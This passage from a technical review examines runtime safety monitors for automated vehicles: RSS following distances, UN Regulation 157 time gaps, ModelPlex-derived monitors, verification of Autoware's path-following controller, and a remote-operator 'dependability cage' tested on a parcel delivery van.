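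The lead car's braking limit is the hardest of the four to observe. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the follower cannot know it. A camera can distinguish a lorry from a sports car, which narrows the range of plausible limits, but only a hard stop can reveal that the assumed limit was too low. If the lead car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, the gap on a dry road should have been 50 m.

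Updating the parameters during a drive can introduce an error, because the proof assumes that the follower brakes less hard than the lead car. Suppose a car that brakes at 6 m/s² follows a lorry that brakes at 5 m/s², both at 30 m/s. The formula gives a safe distance of 5.3 m, but the gap shrinks by 7 m while both vehicles are still moving, so they would collide. A monitor that uses live estimates must check that *b*₁ is still smaller than *b*₂, or calculate the smallest gap over the whole manoeuvre.

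### Rules of the road as database queries

*Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles using Assertion Checking* (Harper, Chance et al., 2021) builds runtime checks from rules for human drivers by translating parts of the UK Highway Code into database queries. At each time step, the database receives the vehicles' positions and speeds, and each query returns a pass or a fail. The same queries can run in a simulator before release and on the car afterwards, with only the data source changing. The researchers suggest that the results could also help settle liability after a crash.

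For Rule 126 of the Code, the database uses the car's speed to mark out two areas on the road ahead, one for the thinking distance and one for the braking distance. These correspond to the first parts of the RSS calculation, without subtracting the braking distance of the car ahead. In the team's main example, overtaking, a query based on Rule 162 checks whether the nearest oncoming vehicle is far enough away when the car begins to enter the other lane to pass a parked vehicle.

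As Harper and colleagues describe them, the two areas depend on the car's speed, so this checks the state under fixed assumptions about the brakes and the road. But under Rule 126 of the Highway Code, drivers on faster roads should leave a gap of at least two seconds, and at least twice that in the wet. A full translation of the rule would therefore have to account for the weather as well as the speed.

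### A monitor that changes the commands

A monitor can also intervene before the gap becomes too short. Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, placed a program called an enforcer between a car's adaptive cruise control and the car itself. The enforcer could delay, suppress or insert commands to keep the car more than 10 m behind the vehicle in front, even if the cruise control was faulty.

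To decide when to intervene, the researchers calculated a speed-distance curve, which gives the highest permitted speed at each distance from the lead car:

*v*safe = √(*v*₂² + 2 · *K* · (*D* − 10))

Here *D* is the current distance in metres, *v*₂ is the lead car's speed and *K* is the follower's maximum braking, which they set at 6 m/s². They divided the curve into four regions and permitted fewer commands as the car got closer.

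In the simulated example, the car starts 95 m behind a vehicle that travels at a constant 50 km/h. The car's faulty cruise control keeps accelerating, and without the enforcer the distance falls below 10 m. The enforcer delays the first acceleration by 0.29 seconds, until the car is far enough back. At 5.22 seconds it inserts a command to hold the speed. It suppresses another acceleration at 9 seconds, when the distance is 79 m, and makes the car slow down at 10.67 seconds. The distance then stays above 10 m.

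The curve is cautious in that it ignores the distance the lead car covers while the follower slows, but it relies on the lead car keeping its speed. It allows the follower to drive at 50 km/h with only 10 m to spare, whereas RSS with the dry-road parameters requires nearly 14 m at that speed in case the lead car brakes. If the lead driver brakes hard, the cars might collide even if the enforcer has kept to its rule until then.

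Sarwar and colleagues report an average response time of 4.67 milliseconds per command, which is negligible. But the enforcer receives new measurements only once a second, so if the lead car begins to brake just after a measurement, almost a second can pass before the enforcer can detect it. The response time *ρ* includes this wait.

### Who chooses the values?

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the parameters, because the values determine what one driver may assume about another. IEEE 2846, a technical standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumption about reasonably foreseeable behaviour that a safety model for automated driving must include, such as how hard a vehicle ahead may brake. It doesn't prescribe the values, so a manufacturer can follow the standard and still choose a limit that is too low for the roads where its cars drive.

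Regulators have prescribed some gaps directly. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads with a central barrier and no pedestrians or cyclists. A driver must be ready to take over. Up to 60 km/h, the system must keep a minimum time gap that grows with speed. Above 60 km/h, it must keep the minimum distance set by the country where the car is driving.

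The next table compares the prescribed gap for cars with the RSS gap when both vehicles travel at the same speed. The RSS figures use the response time and acceleration from the earlier example.

| Speed | Time gap in Regulation 157 | Distance in Regulation 157 | RSS, dry road (6 and 8 m/s²) | RSS, follower brakes less well (4 and 8 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km/h | 1.2 s | 6.7 m | 4.7 m | 6.5 m |
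| 40 km/h | 1.4 s | 15.6 m | 10.3 m | 16.4 m |
| 60 km/h | 1.6 s | 26.7 m | 17.2 m | 30.2 m |

The prescribed gap is generous on a dry road. At 60 km/h it is enough if the follower can brake at about 4.4 m/s² or harder. A car that can brake at only 4 m/s² could therefore keep the gap given in the table and still be too close.

Other parts of the regulation are meant to prevent this. The system must adapt its speed to bad weather, and it must avoid hitting a lead vehicle that brakes at full force. The table sets only a minimum gap, so a manufacturer whose car needs a longer gap in the rain has to provide one. The car can easily check the minimum gap with a distance sensor, but to check the other requirements it needs estimates of grip and braking, which are hard to obtain.

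The numbers come from existing rules for human-driven cars. At a 2021 UN meeting, the Korean expert explained that traffic rules governed the time gaps and that the reference braking values came from the UN regulation on car brakes, according to minutes published by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. For lorries and buses, Regulation 157 requires longer gaps, such as 40 m at 60 km/h.

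### Handing over to the driver

When the lane keeping system cannot continue, for example because the weather is too bad, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over, and keeps driving in the meantime. It must step up the warning within 4 seconds. If the driver still doesn't respond, it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand. After a severe failure, it may start the manoeuvre immediately. The system brakes to a standstill with the same 4 m/s² target as in the EU rules. It stops on the hard shoulder if it can get there and otherwise in its lane, where a stopped car can itself be a hazard.

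These steps are too slow to correct a gap that is already too short. At 30 m/s, the car covers 300 m in the 10 seconds before the manoeuvre starts and at least another 112 m before it stops. If the road has become slippery, the system has to lengthen the gap while it waits for the driver to take over. If a collision is imminent, the regulation requires an emergency manoeuvre, with full braking if necessary.

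### When another car cuts in

A driver who changes lanes in front of the follower can suddenly shorten the gap from 60 m to 20 m. The single-lane RSS proof doesn't cover this, because it assumes that the gap shrinks gradually and that the follower can react as soon as the gap reaches the minimum. RSS has a separate rule against reckless cut-ins, which places the responsibility on the driver who cuts in, but the follower still has to respond to the short gap.

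All four parameters may still be correct after a cut-in, so a monitor should not treat the short gap as a failed assumption. A safe stop would also be a poor response, because the follower usually only has to drop back. Suppose all the cars are travelling at 30 m/s on a dry road and the new lead car cuts in 20 m ahead. If the follower slows to 28 m/s at a gentle 1 m/s², its minimum gap falls from 39 m to 28 m, and the actual gap reaches 28 m after about five seconds. The follower can return to 30 m/s once the gap has grown to 39 m, which takes about 12 seconds in all.

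During the first five seconds, nothing guarantees that the follower could stop in time if the new lead car braked hard. The follower could shorten this period by braking harder, but that would endanger or delay the cars behind. Regulation 157 requires the system to restore the gap at the next opportunity without harsh braking, unless an emergency manoeuvre becomes necessary, and to avoid sending a growing wave of braking back through the traffic. The single-lane RSS rule, applied literally, would require the follower to brake at 6 m/s² or harder until the gap was long enough, but Regulation 157 classes any braking above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

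The regulation also limits which cut-ins a system must be able to survive. It uses the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the difference in speed. If the other car is slower and keeps its speed, and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a crash whenever

time to collision > *v*rel / (2 · 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where *v*rel is the difference in speed. The first term is the time to collision that a car needs in order to lose its extra speed by braking at 6 m/s², and the 0.35 seconds allow for a delay. If the other car is 10 m/s slower, the threshold is 1.18 seconds, or just under 12 m.

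This threshold assumes braking at 6 m/s². At 4 m/s², it would be 16 m instead of 12 m. It also assumes that the other car doesn't brake. For a follower at 30 m/s behind a car at 20 m/s, the dry-road RSS gap is 70 m, so a gap monitor would raise an alarm long before the gap shrank to 12 m. A designer could let the monitor tolerate a short gap after a cut-in, as long as the gap is growing, and trigger emergency braking only if a collision becomes imminent.

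### The newer UN rules

According to the summaries in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), the first four supplements to the 2023 text of Regulation 157 concern matters such as data recording, electromagnetic interference and lane changes, and do not change the following distance.

A broader regulation could eventually replace the table for some cars. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). They are not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft regulation on 30 July, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object.

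The new rules rely heavily on general duties. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), an automated vehicle must avoid colliding with objects that matter for safety and comply with traffic law. The manufacturer must support this with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, which an authority or assessor reviews. The manufacturer must also monitor the system's performance after release.

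A proposed amendment described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) would exempt a lane keeping system from Regulation 157 if it already has approval under the new regulation. The time-gap table would then no longer apply to such a car. A duty to avoid collisions doesn't specify how hard the car ahead might brake, so the manufacturer would have to state its assumed value in the safety case, where a reviewer could challenge it.

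### Gaps in dense traffic

The main objection to worst-case rules, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise themselves, is that the gaps are too long for busy roads. If the follower assumes that the lead car might stop instantly, it has to treat every car ahead as stationary, and traffic can't flow normally. At 30 m/s this means a gap of 95 m. With cars 5 m long, a lane then carries about 1,080 cars an hour, compared with about 2,450 at the dry-road gap of 39 m and about 1,280 at 79 m. A long gap also lets other drivers cut in, and the follower has to drop back each time.

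Regulators may also object, because the draft UN regulation has a provision on unreasonable disruption of traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) describes proposed guidance under which other drivers may still have to adjust their speed in normal situations, such as when an automated car slows for traffic lights. Always leaving a 95 m gap would be harder to defend than slowing for lights.

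The RSS researchers reply that the parameters should be reasonable rather than extreme. They also expect automated cars to react faster and brake more effectively than human drivers, which shortens the required gap without new assumptions about other people. If the follower in the dry-road example could brake at 8 m/s², as hard as the lead car, a gap of 19 m would be enough. *Vision Zero* (2019) extends the approach to driver assistance with a system that brakes preventively and preserves the RSS guarantees as long as everybody complies with the rules.

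The reply is sound for the follower's own abilities, because an automated car can measure its response time and engineers can test its brakes. But assuming "reasonable" limits for the lead car means accepting that some drivers will exceed them. Good tyres on dry asphalt can allow braking at more than 8 m/s². If the lead car brakes at 10 m/s², a follower exactly 39 m behind could hit it at about 42 km/h.

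Runtime checks help with only part of this trade-off. If the car can recognise a slippery road in time, it can follow at 39 m on dry days instead of leaving 79 m all year. Runtime checks can't reduce the margin for the lead car's braking, because the follower finds out too late how hard the lead car will brake. Someone has to decide in advance how much extra distance to leave for the rare driver who brakes harder than expected.

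## Monitors derived from the verified model: from ModelPlex to Autoware

Engineers wrote the monitors for the delivery robot and the following car by hand, after working out which quantities each proof depended on. They can easily miss one, such as the robot's reaction radius, which its monitor did not check. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2014) calculates the monitor from the verified model instead. As long as a vehicle passes the resulting checks, the proof applies to its current drive.

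### A braking rule in one line

ModelPlex uses differential dynamic logic, which describes systems where software makes decisions at intervals and the vehicle moves continuously in between. A model in this logic is a short program that can contain differential equations. KeYmaera X, the theorem prover used to confirm the RSS rule, checks proofs about such programs.

Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019), in *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, give a one-line model of a vehicle approaching a point that it must not pass:

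((?*d* ≥ *T*·*V*; *v* := ∗; ?0 ≤ *v* ≤ *V*) ∪ *v* := 0); *t* := 0; {*d*′ = −*v*, *t*′ = 1 & *t* ≤ *T*}

Here *d* is the distance to the point, *v* the speed, *V* the top speed and *T* the longest time between two decisions. A question mark introduces a condition, := ∗ means "choose any number", ∪ means "or", and *d*′ is the rate at which *d* changes. If the vehicle is at least *T*·*V* from the point, it may choose any speed up to *V*. Otherwise it must stop. It keeps the chosen speed for at most *T* seconds and then decides again.

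If α stands for this line, the safety property is:

*d* ≥ 0 ⇒ [α∗] *d* ≥ 0

The star means that the cycle repeats any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". The proof has two cases. If a cycle begins at least *T*·*V* from the point, the vehicle cannot pass the point in that cycle, because it covers at most *T*·*V* in *T* seconds. If the cycle begins closer, the vehicle stands still.

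### From the model to two sensor readings

A monitor that checked only whether *d* ≥ 0 would be useless, because by the time the condition failed the vehicle would have passed the point. Mitsch and Platzer check whether one cycle of the model could have led from the previous reading to the current one:

⟨α⟩ (*d* = *d*⁺ ∧ *v* = *v*⁺ ∧ *t* = *t*⁺)

The plus signs mark the current reading, and the angle brackets mean "after at least one possible run".

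A vehicle could not evaluate this formula quickly, because it contains a free choice and a differential equation. The theorem prover therefore simplifies it in advance. It replaces the free choice with the speed that the vehicle will record, and the differential equation with its solution. Only arithmetic remains:

(*v*⁺ = 0 or (*d* ≥ *T*·*V* and 0 ≤ *v*⁺ ≤ *V*)) and *d*⁺ = *d* − *v*⁺·*t*⁺ and 0 ≤ *t*⁺ ≤ *T*

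The prover cannot settle this condition at design time because it depends on readings that don't exist yet. The vehicle completes the proof during the drive by substituting the readings into the condition. Each passed check shows that one more cycle fits the model. If every check passes, the whole drive is a run of the model, so the safety proof covers it. In the bridge formula of Li and colleagues, this condition is a part of the assumption A that the vehicle can check.

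The next table uses illustrative values of 2 m/s for *V* and 0.5 seconds for *T*, so the vehicle may drive only if it is at least 1 m from the point.

| Distance before | Speed | Time | Distance after | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 m | 2 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.2 m | passes |
| 0.8 m | 1 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.3 m | fails, because the vehicle should have stopped |
| 1.2 m | 2 m/s | 0.5 s | 0.1 m | fails, because the vehicle moved 1.1 m instead of 1 m |
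| 1.2 m | 2 m/s | 0.55 s | 0.1 m | fails, because the next decision came too late |

The vehicle stays short of the point in all four rows. In the second row it was never in danger, since it could cover only half a metre at that speed, but the model is stricter than necessary and doesn't allow the command.

Even for a model this small, an engineer could copy the conditions wrongly. For example, they might require *t*⁺ = 0 because the program sets *t* to zero, but the clock has been running since then. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) warn of this mistake in a similar model of a water tank, in a longer version of *ModelPlex*. Larger models leave far more room for error. Mitsch and Platzer's monitor for a complete cruise-control model contained 1,111 arithmetic, comparison and logical operators, and one for a speed-limit system contained 19,850.

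### Checking before and after the vehicle moves

ModelPlex can produce three monitors from one model. The controller monitor checks a command before it reaches the motors. In the second row of the table, it would reject the speed of 1 m/s and make the vehicle stop instead. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) calls such violations recoverable, because the vehicle can discard the command before it has any physical effect.

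The model monitor compares complete readings at the start of the next cycle, so it also detects the unexpected movement in the third row and the late decision in the fourth, but only after the vehicle has moved. If the vehicle had travelled 0.3 m too far instead of 0.1 m, it would have passed the point before the alarm.

To avoid such late alarms, the prediction monitor calculates the worst effect a command could have before the next decision. Engineers must first state how far the real movement can deviate from the model. Suppose the vehicle may travel up to 10% faster than commanded. At 1.05 m from the point, the controller monitor accepts a commanded speed of 2 m/s, but the prediction monitor rejects it because the vehicle could cover 1.1 m before the next decision.

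This limit on the deviation is itself an assumption, and Mitsch and Platzer show that no guarantee is possible without one. If the limit is wrong, the model monitor can still detect the deviation at the next reading, but the fallback may come too late.

They tested two of the monitors on a simulated water tank that must not overflow. The controller made a decision every 2 seconds. At 4 seconds it chose too large an inflow, and the controller monitor replaced the command with one that drained the tank. Between 12 and 14 seconds, slightly more water flowed in than the controller had commanded. The controller monitor could not detect this, because the command was allowed. The model monitor detected it at 14 seconds, and the water stayed below the tank's limit only because the disturbance was small.

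### One description for the proof and the monitor

Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues apply a similar idea to a program's environment in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (2018). They generate both the environment model for the model checker and the runtime monitor from one description of the events that can occur, so the monitor checks the same assumptions that the proof relies on.

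Their example is a cruise-control program that receives four signals: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car has reached its speed limit, whether the driver is braking, and whether the driver is accelerating. With every combination of signals allowed, the model checker needed 949 states and about 20 minutes. The researchers then assumed that the driver never presses both pedals at once and accelerates only when it is safe. This reduced the search to 355 states and under 5 minutes.

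They also changed the program so that it could no longer override the driver. The safety property was now true only under the assumption about safe acceleration. In a simple motorway simulator, they could cause a crash by accelerating when it was unsafe. The monitor recorded the violation as it happened but did nothing to prevent the crash.

If a violation occurs in testing, Ferrando and colleagues want developers to revise the assumption, repeat the proof and test again. In this example they would also have to change the program, because the property is false without the assumption. After deployment there is no time for this, so the car has to hand control to a person, switch to a fail-safe system or determine whether it is still safe in the current situation.

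### Simpler models and real vehicles

The two assumptions about the driver made the proof four times faster, but each added a way for real behaviour to deviate from the model. Simplifying the physics has the same two effects. The proof of the one-line model takes only a few sentences because the model assumes that the vehicle can change speed instantly. A real vehicle braking from 2 m/s at 4 m/s² needs half a metre to stop, so its readings would violate the model whenever it braked.

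Other simplifications make a model harder to violate. The one-line model permits any speed up to *V*, so it covers many different controllers, and the proof doesn't depend on how they set their speed.

Exact equations are a particular problem because no sensor reading will satisfy *d*⁺ = *d* − *v*⁺·*t*⁺ exactly. Mitsch and Platzer acknowledge that a monitor for an exact model would trigger the fallback rather often, and add bounded sensor errors and disturbances to the model. If the one-line model allowed the vehicle to travel up to 10% faster than commanded, the reading in the third row of the table would pass, but the vehicle would have to stop whenever it was less than 1.1 m from the point, instead of 1 m.

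Bohrer and colleagues measured how well a simple model fits a more realistic vehicle. Their model describes a robot that follows lines and arcs between waypoints, with a tolerance for small deviations. The safety proof took 279 manual interactions with KeYmaera X and almost 54,000 automatic steps. They then ran the monitor, with a tolerance of 1 m, in a car simulator with more detailed physics. The table shows how often the car's movement violated the model for the automatic controller with the lowest overall failure rate and for amateur human drivers.

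| Course | Automatic controller | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Medium turns, medium speed | 8% | 41% |
| Tight turns, low speed | 4% | 21% |
| Wide curves, about 29 m/s | 66% | 48% |

The simulations produced no safety violations, and the researchers write that the formal guarantees apply "most of the time". This is true of the automatic controller on the two slower courses, but on the fast course the proof did not apply at two out of three checks.

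### Autoware's path-following controller

Autoware is an open-source driving platform that companies and researchers use in real vehicles. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*, by Daisuke Ishii, applies the method to Autoware's controller, which keeps a car on its planned path. The planning software supplies waypoints, each with a position, a direction and a speed. The controller turns them into a steering angle and an acceleration, by default every 0.03 seconds.

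Ishii first wrote a detailed model, which treats the car as a bicycle with one steerable wheel. Its equations contain sines, cosines and tangents, which make proofs in KeYmaera X difficult. Ishii therefore adapted the simpler model by Bohrer and colleagues, in which the car stays at the origin and the waypoint moves towards it:

*x*′ = *v*(*k*·*y* − 1), *y*′ = −*v*·*k*·*x*, *v*′ = *a*

The waypoint is *x* metres ahead of the car and *y* metres to its left, *v* is the car's speed, *k* the curvature of its path and *a* its acceleration. The trigonometric functions disappear without any loss of accuracy. Ishii also replaced Autoware's control method with a free choice of curvature and acceleration within two conditions:

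- **Path:** the waypoint lies within a narrow band around the arc that the car is driving.
- **Speed:** the acceleration is within its limits, and the car either has the right speed for the waypoint or has enough distance left to reach it.

Ishii proved two properties of this model in KeYmaera X. The safety property is that the car always stays in the band, and that its speed is within the planned range whenever it is close to the waypoint. The liveness property is that a moving car with the waypoint ahead of it can always get there at the right speed. This means only that a suitable series of accelerations exists, and Autoware might not choose it. Ishii had to construct both proofs from scratch because KeYmaera X no longer includes some of the proof tools that Bohrer and colleagues used.

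A further proof, done on paper, shows that everything the detailed model does is also possible in the simple one, as long as the car starts in a permitted state and both conditions hold at every step.

Ishii calls the method a manual implementation of ModelPlex, but no theorem prover has confirmed that the handwritten checks are complete. ModelPlex's model monitor would also compare successive positions with the equations of motion, which Ishii's checks don't do. If the car skidded, the monitor would raise an alarm only once the skid affected the path or speed condition.

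### Results from recorded drives

Ishii used two simulators to run 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo. In each task, the car started from rest, drove to a goal and stopped. One simulator, called Simple here, uses a bicycle model like the one in the proof. The other, AWSIM, has a physics engine and is more realistic. A script divided the recordings into overlapping sections, about 2,700 for Simple and 2,000 for AWSIM. Each section begins with the car heading for a waypoint and ends when the car arrives.

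The table gives the results for tolerances of 0.2 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed. The car "reached" a waypoint if it passed within both.

| Outcome | Simple | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| The car did not start in a permitted state | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| Both conditions held throughout, waypoint reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
| Both conditions held throughout, waypoint missed | 0% | 0% |
| A condition failed, waypoint reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
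| A condition failed, waypoint missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

When a condition failed, the car missed its waypoint in about five out of six cases in Simple and nine out of ten in AWSIM. A miss could be as minor as passing 25 cm away or driving 1 m/s too fast.

The car never missed a waypoint while both conditions held, at any tolerance Ishii tried, so Ishii concludes that the monitor is sound. The result is reassuring about the handwritten checks, but most of it already follows from the safety proof. The band leads to the waypoint, so a car that stays in the band and keeps moving has to pass close by, and the proof covers its speed there. A car could still miss the waypoint by stopping short, but it might not appear in the figures because Ishii excluded sections that did not cover the whole way to the waypoint.

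Ishii also concludes that Autoware reaches its waypoints to within about 0.2 to 0.4 m and 0.8 m/s, the tolerances at which the model fitted Autoware best. In both simulators, the conditions held in more than 98% of the sections in which the car reached its waypoint. The tolerances are not upper limits on the error, because the car still missed some waypoints at 0.2 m.

With a tighter tolerance of 0.05 m, the share of sections in which both conditions held and the car arrived fell to 64% in Simple and 44% in AWSIM. A looser tolerance of 0.8 m increased the share only slightly, to 85% and 81%. One reason the increase was small is that the car must have the right speed before it comes within the tolerance of the waypoint, so a larger tolerance leaves it less distance to speed up or slow down.

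The percentages may also make the results look slightly better than they are. Seven tasks in Simple and 19 in AWSIM produced no recordings because planning or control failed. Ishii doesn't know the exact cause but observed that AWSIM runs tended to fail on the sharpest turns, those with a radius below about 5 m, which are probably among the hardest paths to follow.

### From recordings to a moving car

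All these drives were simulated, and Ishii checked them only afterwards, so a failed condition had no effect on the car. Ishii considers the checks fast enough to run during a drive but leaves this for future work. The cruise-control enforcer by Sarwar and colleagues already intervenes during the drive, though also only in simulation.

The study does not address other traffic either. Ishii defines each task by a start and a goal, without mentioning other vehicles or pedestrians, and lists collision avoidance as future work. The proved properties concern only the planned path, so if the planner drew that path through a parked van, a car following it accurately would pass every check up to the collision.

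A live monitor would also need a suitable response. At 0.2 m and 0.8 m/s, the proof did not fully cover 16% of the sections in Simple and 23% in AWSIM. A car that made a safe stop each time would often halt in the road for being slightly off its path. In the simulations by Bohrer and colleagues, the car braked when its movement no longer fitted the model, then returned to normal control. That response would suit such small errors better.

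## A delivery vehicle with an onboard monitor and a remote operator

Researchers at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, including Aniculaesei from the delivery-robot study, have developed a more gradual response to alarms than a safe stop alone and tried it on a full-size parcel delivery van. The van still stops first, but a remote operator can then let it continue at a lower speed.

### The dependability cage

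The group calls its approach a "dependability cage", a set of monitors that surrounds the driving software and intervenes when it leaves stated limits. The original 2018 design has two monitors. The qualitative monitor checks the vehicle's behaviour against stated safety requirements by determining which actions would be safe in the current situation and comparing them with what the driving software does. The quantitative monitor checks whether the situation resembles those in a database of situations that developers covered in testing.

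The qualitative monitor depends on the quantitative one. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) explains that the qualitative monitor checks behaviour on the assumption that the surroundings match their specification. If they don't, it may approve an unsafe action, and only the quantitative monitor can reveal the mismatch. The quantitative monitor therefore addresses the reality gap more directly.

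When a monitor raises an alarm, the cage also saves data so that developers can add the situation to their tests. TU Clausthal's *RG DACS*, a poster about the approach, distinguishes between tested, observed and real behaviour of the environment. The recordings let developers test what the vehicle has observed, but they cover only situations that a vehicle has already encountered.

The group made faster progress with the qualitative monitor. *Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (2021) reports that researchers had already evaluated it on an industrial prototype of a motorway driving system, using data from German road tests. *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes* (2023) notes that a quantitative monitor needs an efficient way to separate known from unknown sensor data. For this, the 2021 paper proposes an autoencoder, a neural network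 that learns to reproduce its training data and usually reproduces unfamiliar data less accurately.

### A safety zone for a parcel van

The group put the cage on a van in VanAssist, a German research project that ran from 2018 to 2021 with the parcel company DPD as a partner. The delivery worker would walk from door to door while the van drove itself to the next meeting point. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes the connected version, which links the onboard monitor to a remote control centre. The project did not build the quantitative monitor, so the van could not detect when a situation was unlike those in its tests.

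The qualitative monitor checks that the van does not hit a static obstacle and that it drives only when its camera images are usable.

For the first requirement, the monitor calculates a safety zone from the van's speed and steering angle. The inner "clear zone" follows the van's braking path, and the outer "focus zone" adds a constant margin. LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, supplies a set of points. If more than a set number of them fall inside the zone, the monitor assumes there is an obstacle.

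For the second requirement, the monitor measures the sharpness of the camera image. Leaves on the lens and darkness can both reduce sharpness, so the operator has to find the cause. The 2023 paper treats this check as a safety requirement. *Improving Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2025) reclassifies it as a limit of the operational design domain (ODD), under which the van may drive only in suitable light.

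Unlike the delivery robot's trigger distance, the safety zone doesn't depend on how fast obstacles move. Suppose the van drives at 20 km/h, brakes at 4 m/s² and would stop 1 m short of a static obstacle. If the obstacle is instead a pedestrian walking towards the van at 1.4 m/s, they collide after about a second, while the van is still moving at 6 km/h. The requirement covers only static obstacles, but the planned delivery round includes children playing ball in the road.

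### Handing over to the operator

The van has five driving modes:

| Mode | What happens | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Fully autonomous | The van drives itself with the larger safety zone | Driving system |
| Limited autonomous | The van drives itself more slowly with a smaller zone | Driving system and remote operator |
| Remote manual | The operator drives the van from the control centre | Remote operator |
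| In-place manual | A person in the van drives | That person |
| Emergency stop | The van brakes to a standstill and waits | Remote operator |

A handover goes through these steps:

1. The monitor detects an obstacle in the safety zone or an unusable image, and the cage triggers an emergency stop.
2. The cage alerts the control centre, and the operator takes over responsibility for the van.
3. The operator examines the live camera images, the LiDAR points and the safety zone.
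4. If an obstacle blocks only part of the lane, the operator selects the limited mode. If people are in the road, the operator waits until they have left. If leaves cover the camera, the operator asks the delivery worker to remove them.
5. In limited mode, the operator keeps watching and can stop the van.
6. Once past the obstacle, the van asks to return to full autonomy, and the operator checks that the problem is over before agreeing.

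The van never releases itself from an emergency stop. After the delivery worker has cleaned the camera, the operator must confirm from the live images that the problem is solved, and the safety zone must be clear, before the stop is released. This rule is stricter than the delivery robot's, which ended the alarm once the fast obstacles had passed.

A state machine controls the mode changes. Its developers can verify it with a model checker and generate the code from it automatically, which avoids the hand translation used for the robot. According to the 2025 article by Aniculaesei and colleagues, verification ensures that the van stays in a safe state throughout a handover, provided that delays in the data link and between the sensors and the software are negligible. The condition on the data link is an environment assumption about the radio network, and the article doesn't describe a monitor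 for it. The proof also doesn't show that the safety zone is large enough.

### Tests in Braunschweig and Hamburg

In the laboratory, the researchers used a 1:8 scale model car with a LiDAR sensor and a camera, on a track made of one-metre mats. The delivery round had eight steps and three planned emergency stops, for a narrowed road, a person playing with a ball and a covered camera. The monitor triggered the stops as intended. The researchers report only qualitative results and do not give the number of runs, stopping distances or operator response times.

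The researchers tested the full-size van, PLUTO, in Braunschweig with eight LiDAR sensors and four cameras. The extra sensors produced more noise, including "ghost points" where there was no object. The researchers filtered out points near the ground and grouped the rest into objects.

They then drove PLUTO towards a static obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h and adjusted the settings until it stopped at least 1 m short throughout that range. With the noise filter, PLUTO completed several rounds of the track without an unnecessary stop. These drives show that suitable settings exist for this track, but not how well they would work elsewhere. Aniculaesei and colleagues concede in their 2023 paper that the filter doesn't always separate the ground from relevant objects. The researchers tested only parts of the delivery round on the track.

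The 2025 article gives speeds of 5 to 20 m/s (18 to 72 km/h) for what appears to be the same test, and has the cage request the emergency stop "1 m before impact". This can't be right, and the 2023 figures are more plausible, because stopping within 1 m even from 5 m/s requires braking at 12.5 m/s², more than ordinary tyres allow.

*Runtime Safety Assurance of Autonomous Vehicles used for Last-mile Delivery* (Aslam, Aniculaesei and colleagues, 2023) reports a public demonstration on a closed site in Hamburg in 2022. PLUTO now had two LiDAR sensors and two cameras, and a Wi-Fi network connected it to a control room on the site. A parked car narrowed PLUTO's route between the second and third delivery points. PLUTO stopped 1 m from the car, the operator switched it to limited mode, and it drove through the gap to the next delivery point.

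The demonstration is good evidence that the handover can work, but it involved one staged obstacle and a short data link, and the paper doesn't report how long PLUTO had to wait. *DPD Germany trials autonomous electric delivery vehicle with mixed results* (Baker, 2021) reported that DPD still saw navigation problems to solve before the van could go on the road.

### Comparing the camera with LiDAR

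PLUTO's monitor checked whether anything was in the way, but not whether the driving software had recognised it. Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues (2024) added a function monitor to check this in *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception*. It requires two different sensor sources to detect every object inside the safety zone consistently.

The monitor takes one list of objects from camera-based software and another from LiDAR-based software. It discards objects outside the zone and matches the rest between the lists by type, distance, width and height. If an object has no match before a time limit expires, the monitor reports an inconsistency.

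The researchers tested it on a stationary model car with stationary objects:

| Object | Position | LiDAR | Camera | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden dummy | Outside the zone | Detected | Missed | Consistent |
| Wooden dummy | Inside the zone | Detected | Missed | Inconsistent |
| Traffic light | Inside the zone | Detected | Detected | Consistent |

The monitor gave the intended result in all three arrangements, but these were simple and no error rates were reported. It treats two empty lists as consistent, so it cannot detect a pedestrian whom both sensors miss. The researchers left the vehicle's response to future work.

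### Continuing with simpler perception

The 2026 framework by Aslam and colleagues adds the missing quantitative monitor, now called the anomaly monitor, and two ways to keep driving after an alarm. In the first, the vehicle runs several perception models side by side and ignores any model whose output differs from the majority's. In the second, the vehicle switches to simpler software without AI when the anomaly monitor detects something unlike the training data. This software groups LiDAR points and classifies each group by size and shape, treating rectangles as vehicles and cylinders as pedestrians, for example. The vehicle can then continue under restrictions or come to a controlled stop.

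The researchers tested the two monitors separately on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. In the first test, they attached a picture of a car to a box and placed the box on the road. The camera software classified it as a truck, while the LiDAR software didn't recognise a vehicle. When the box entered the safety zone, the function monitor detected the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop. With only two models, a majority vote couldn't show which one was wrong.

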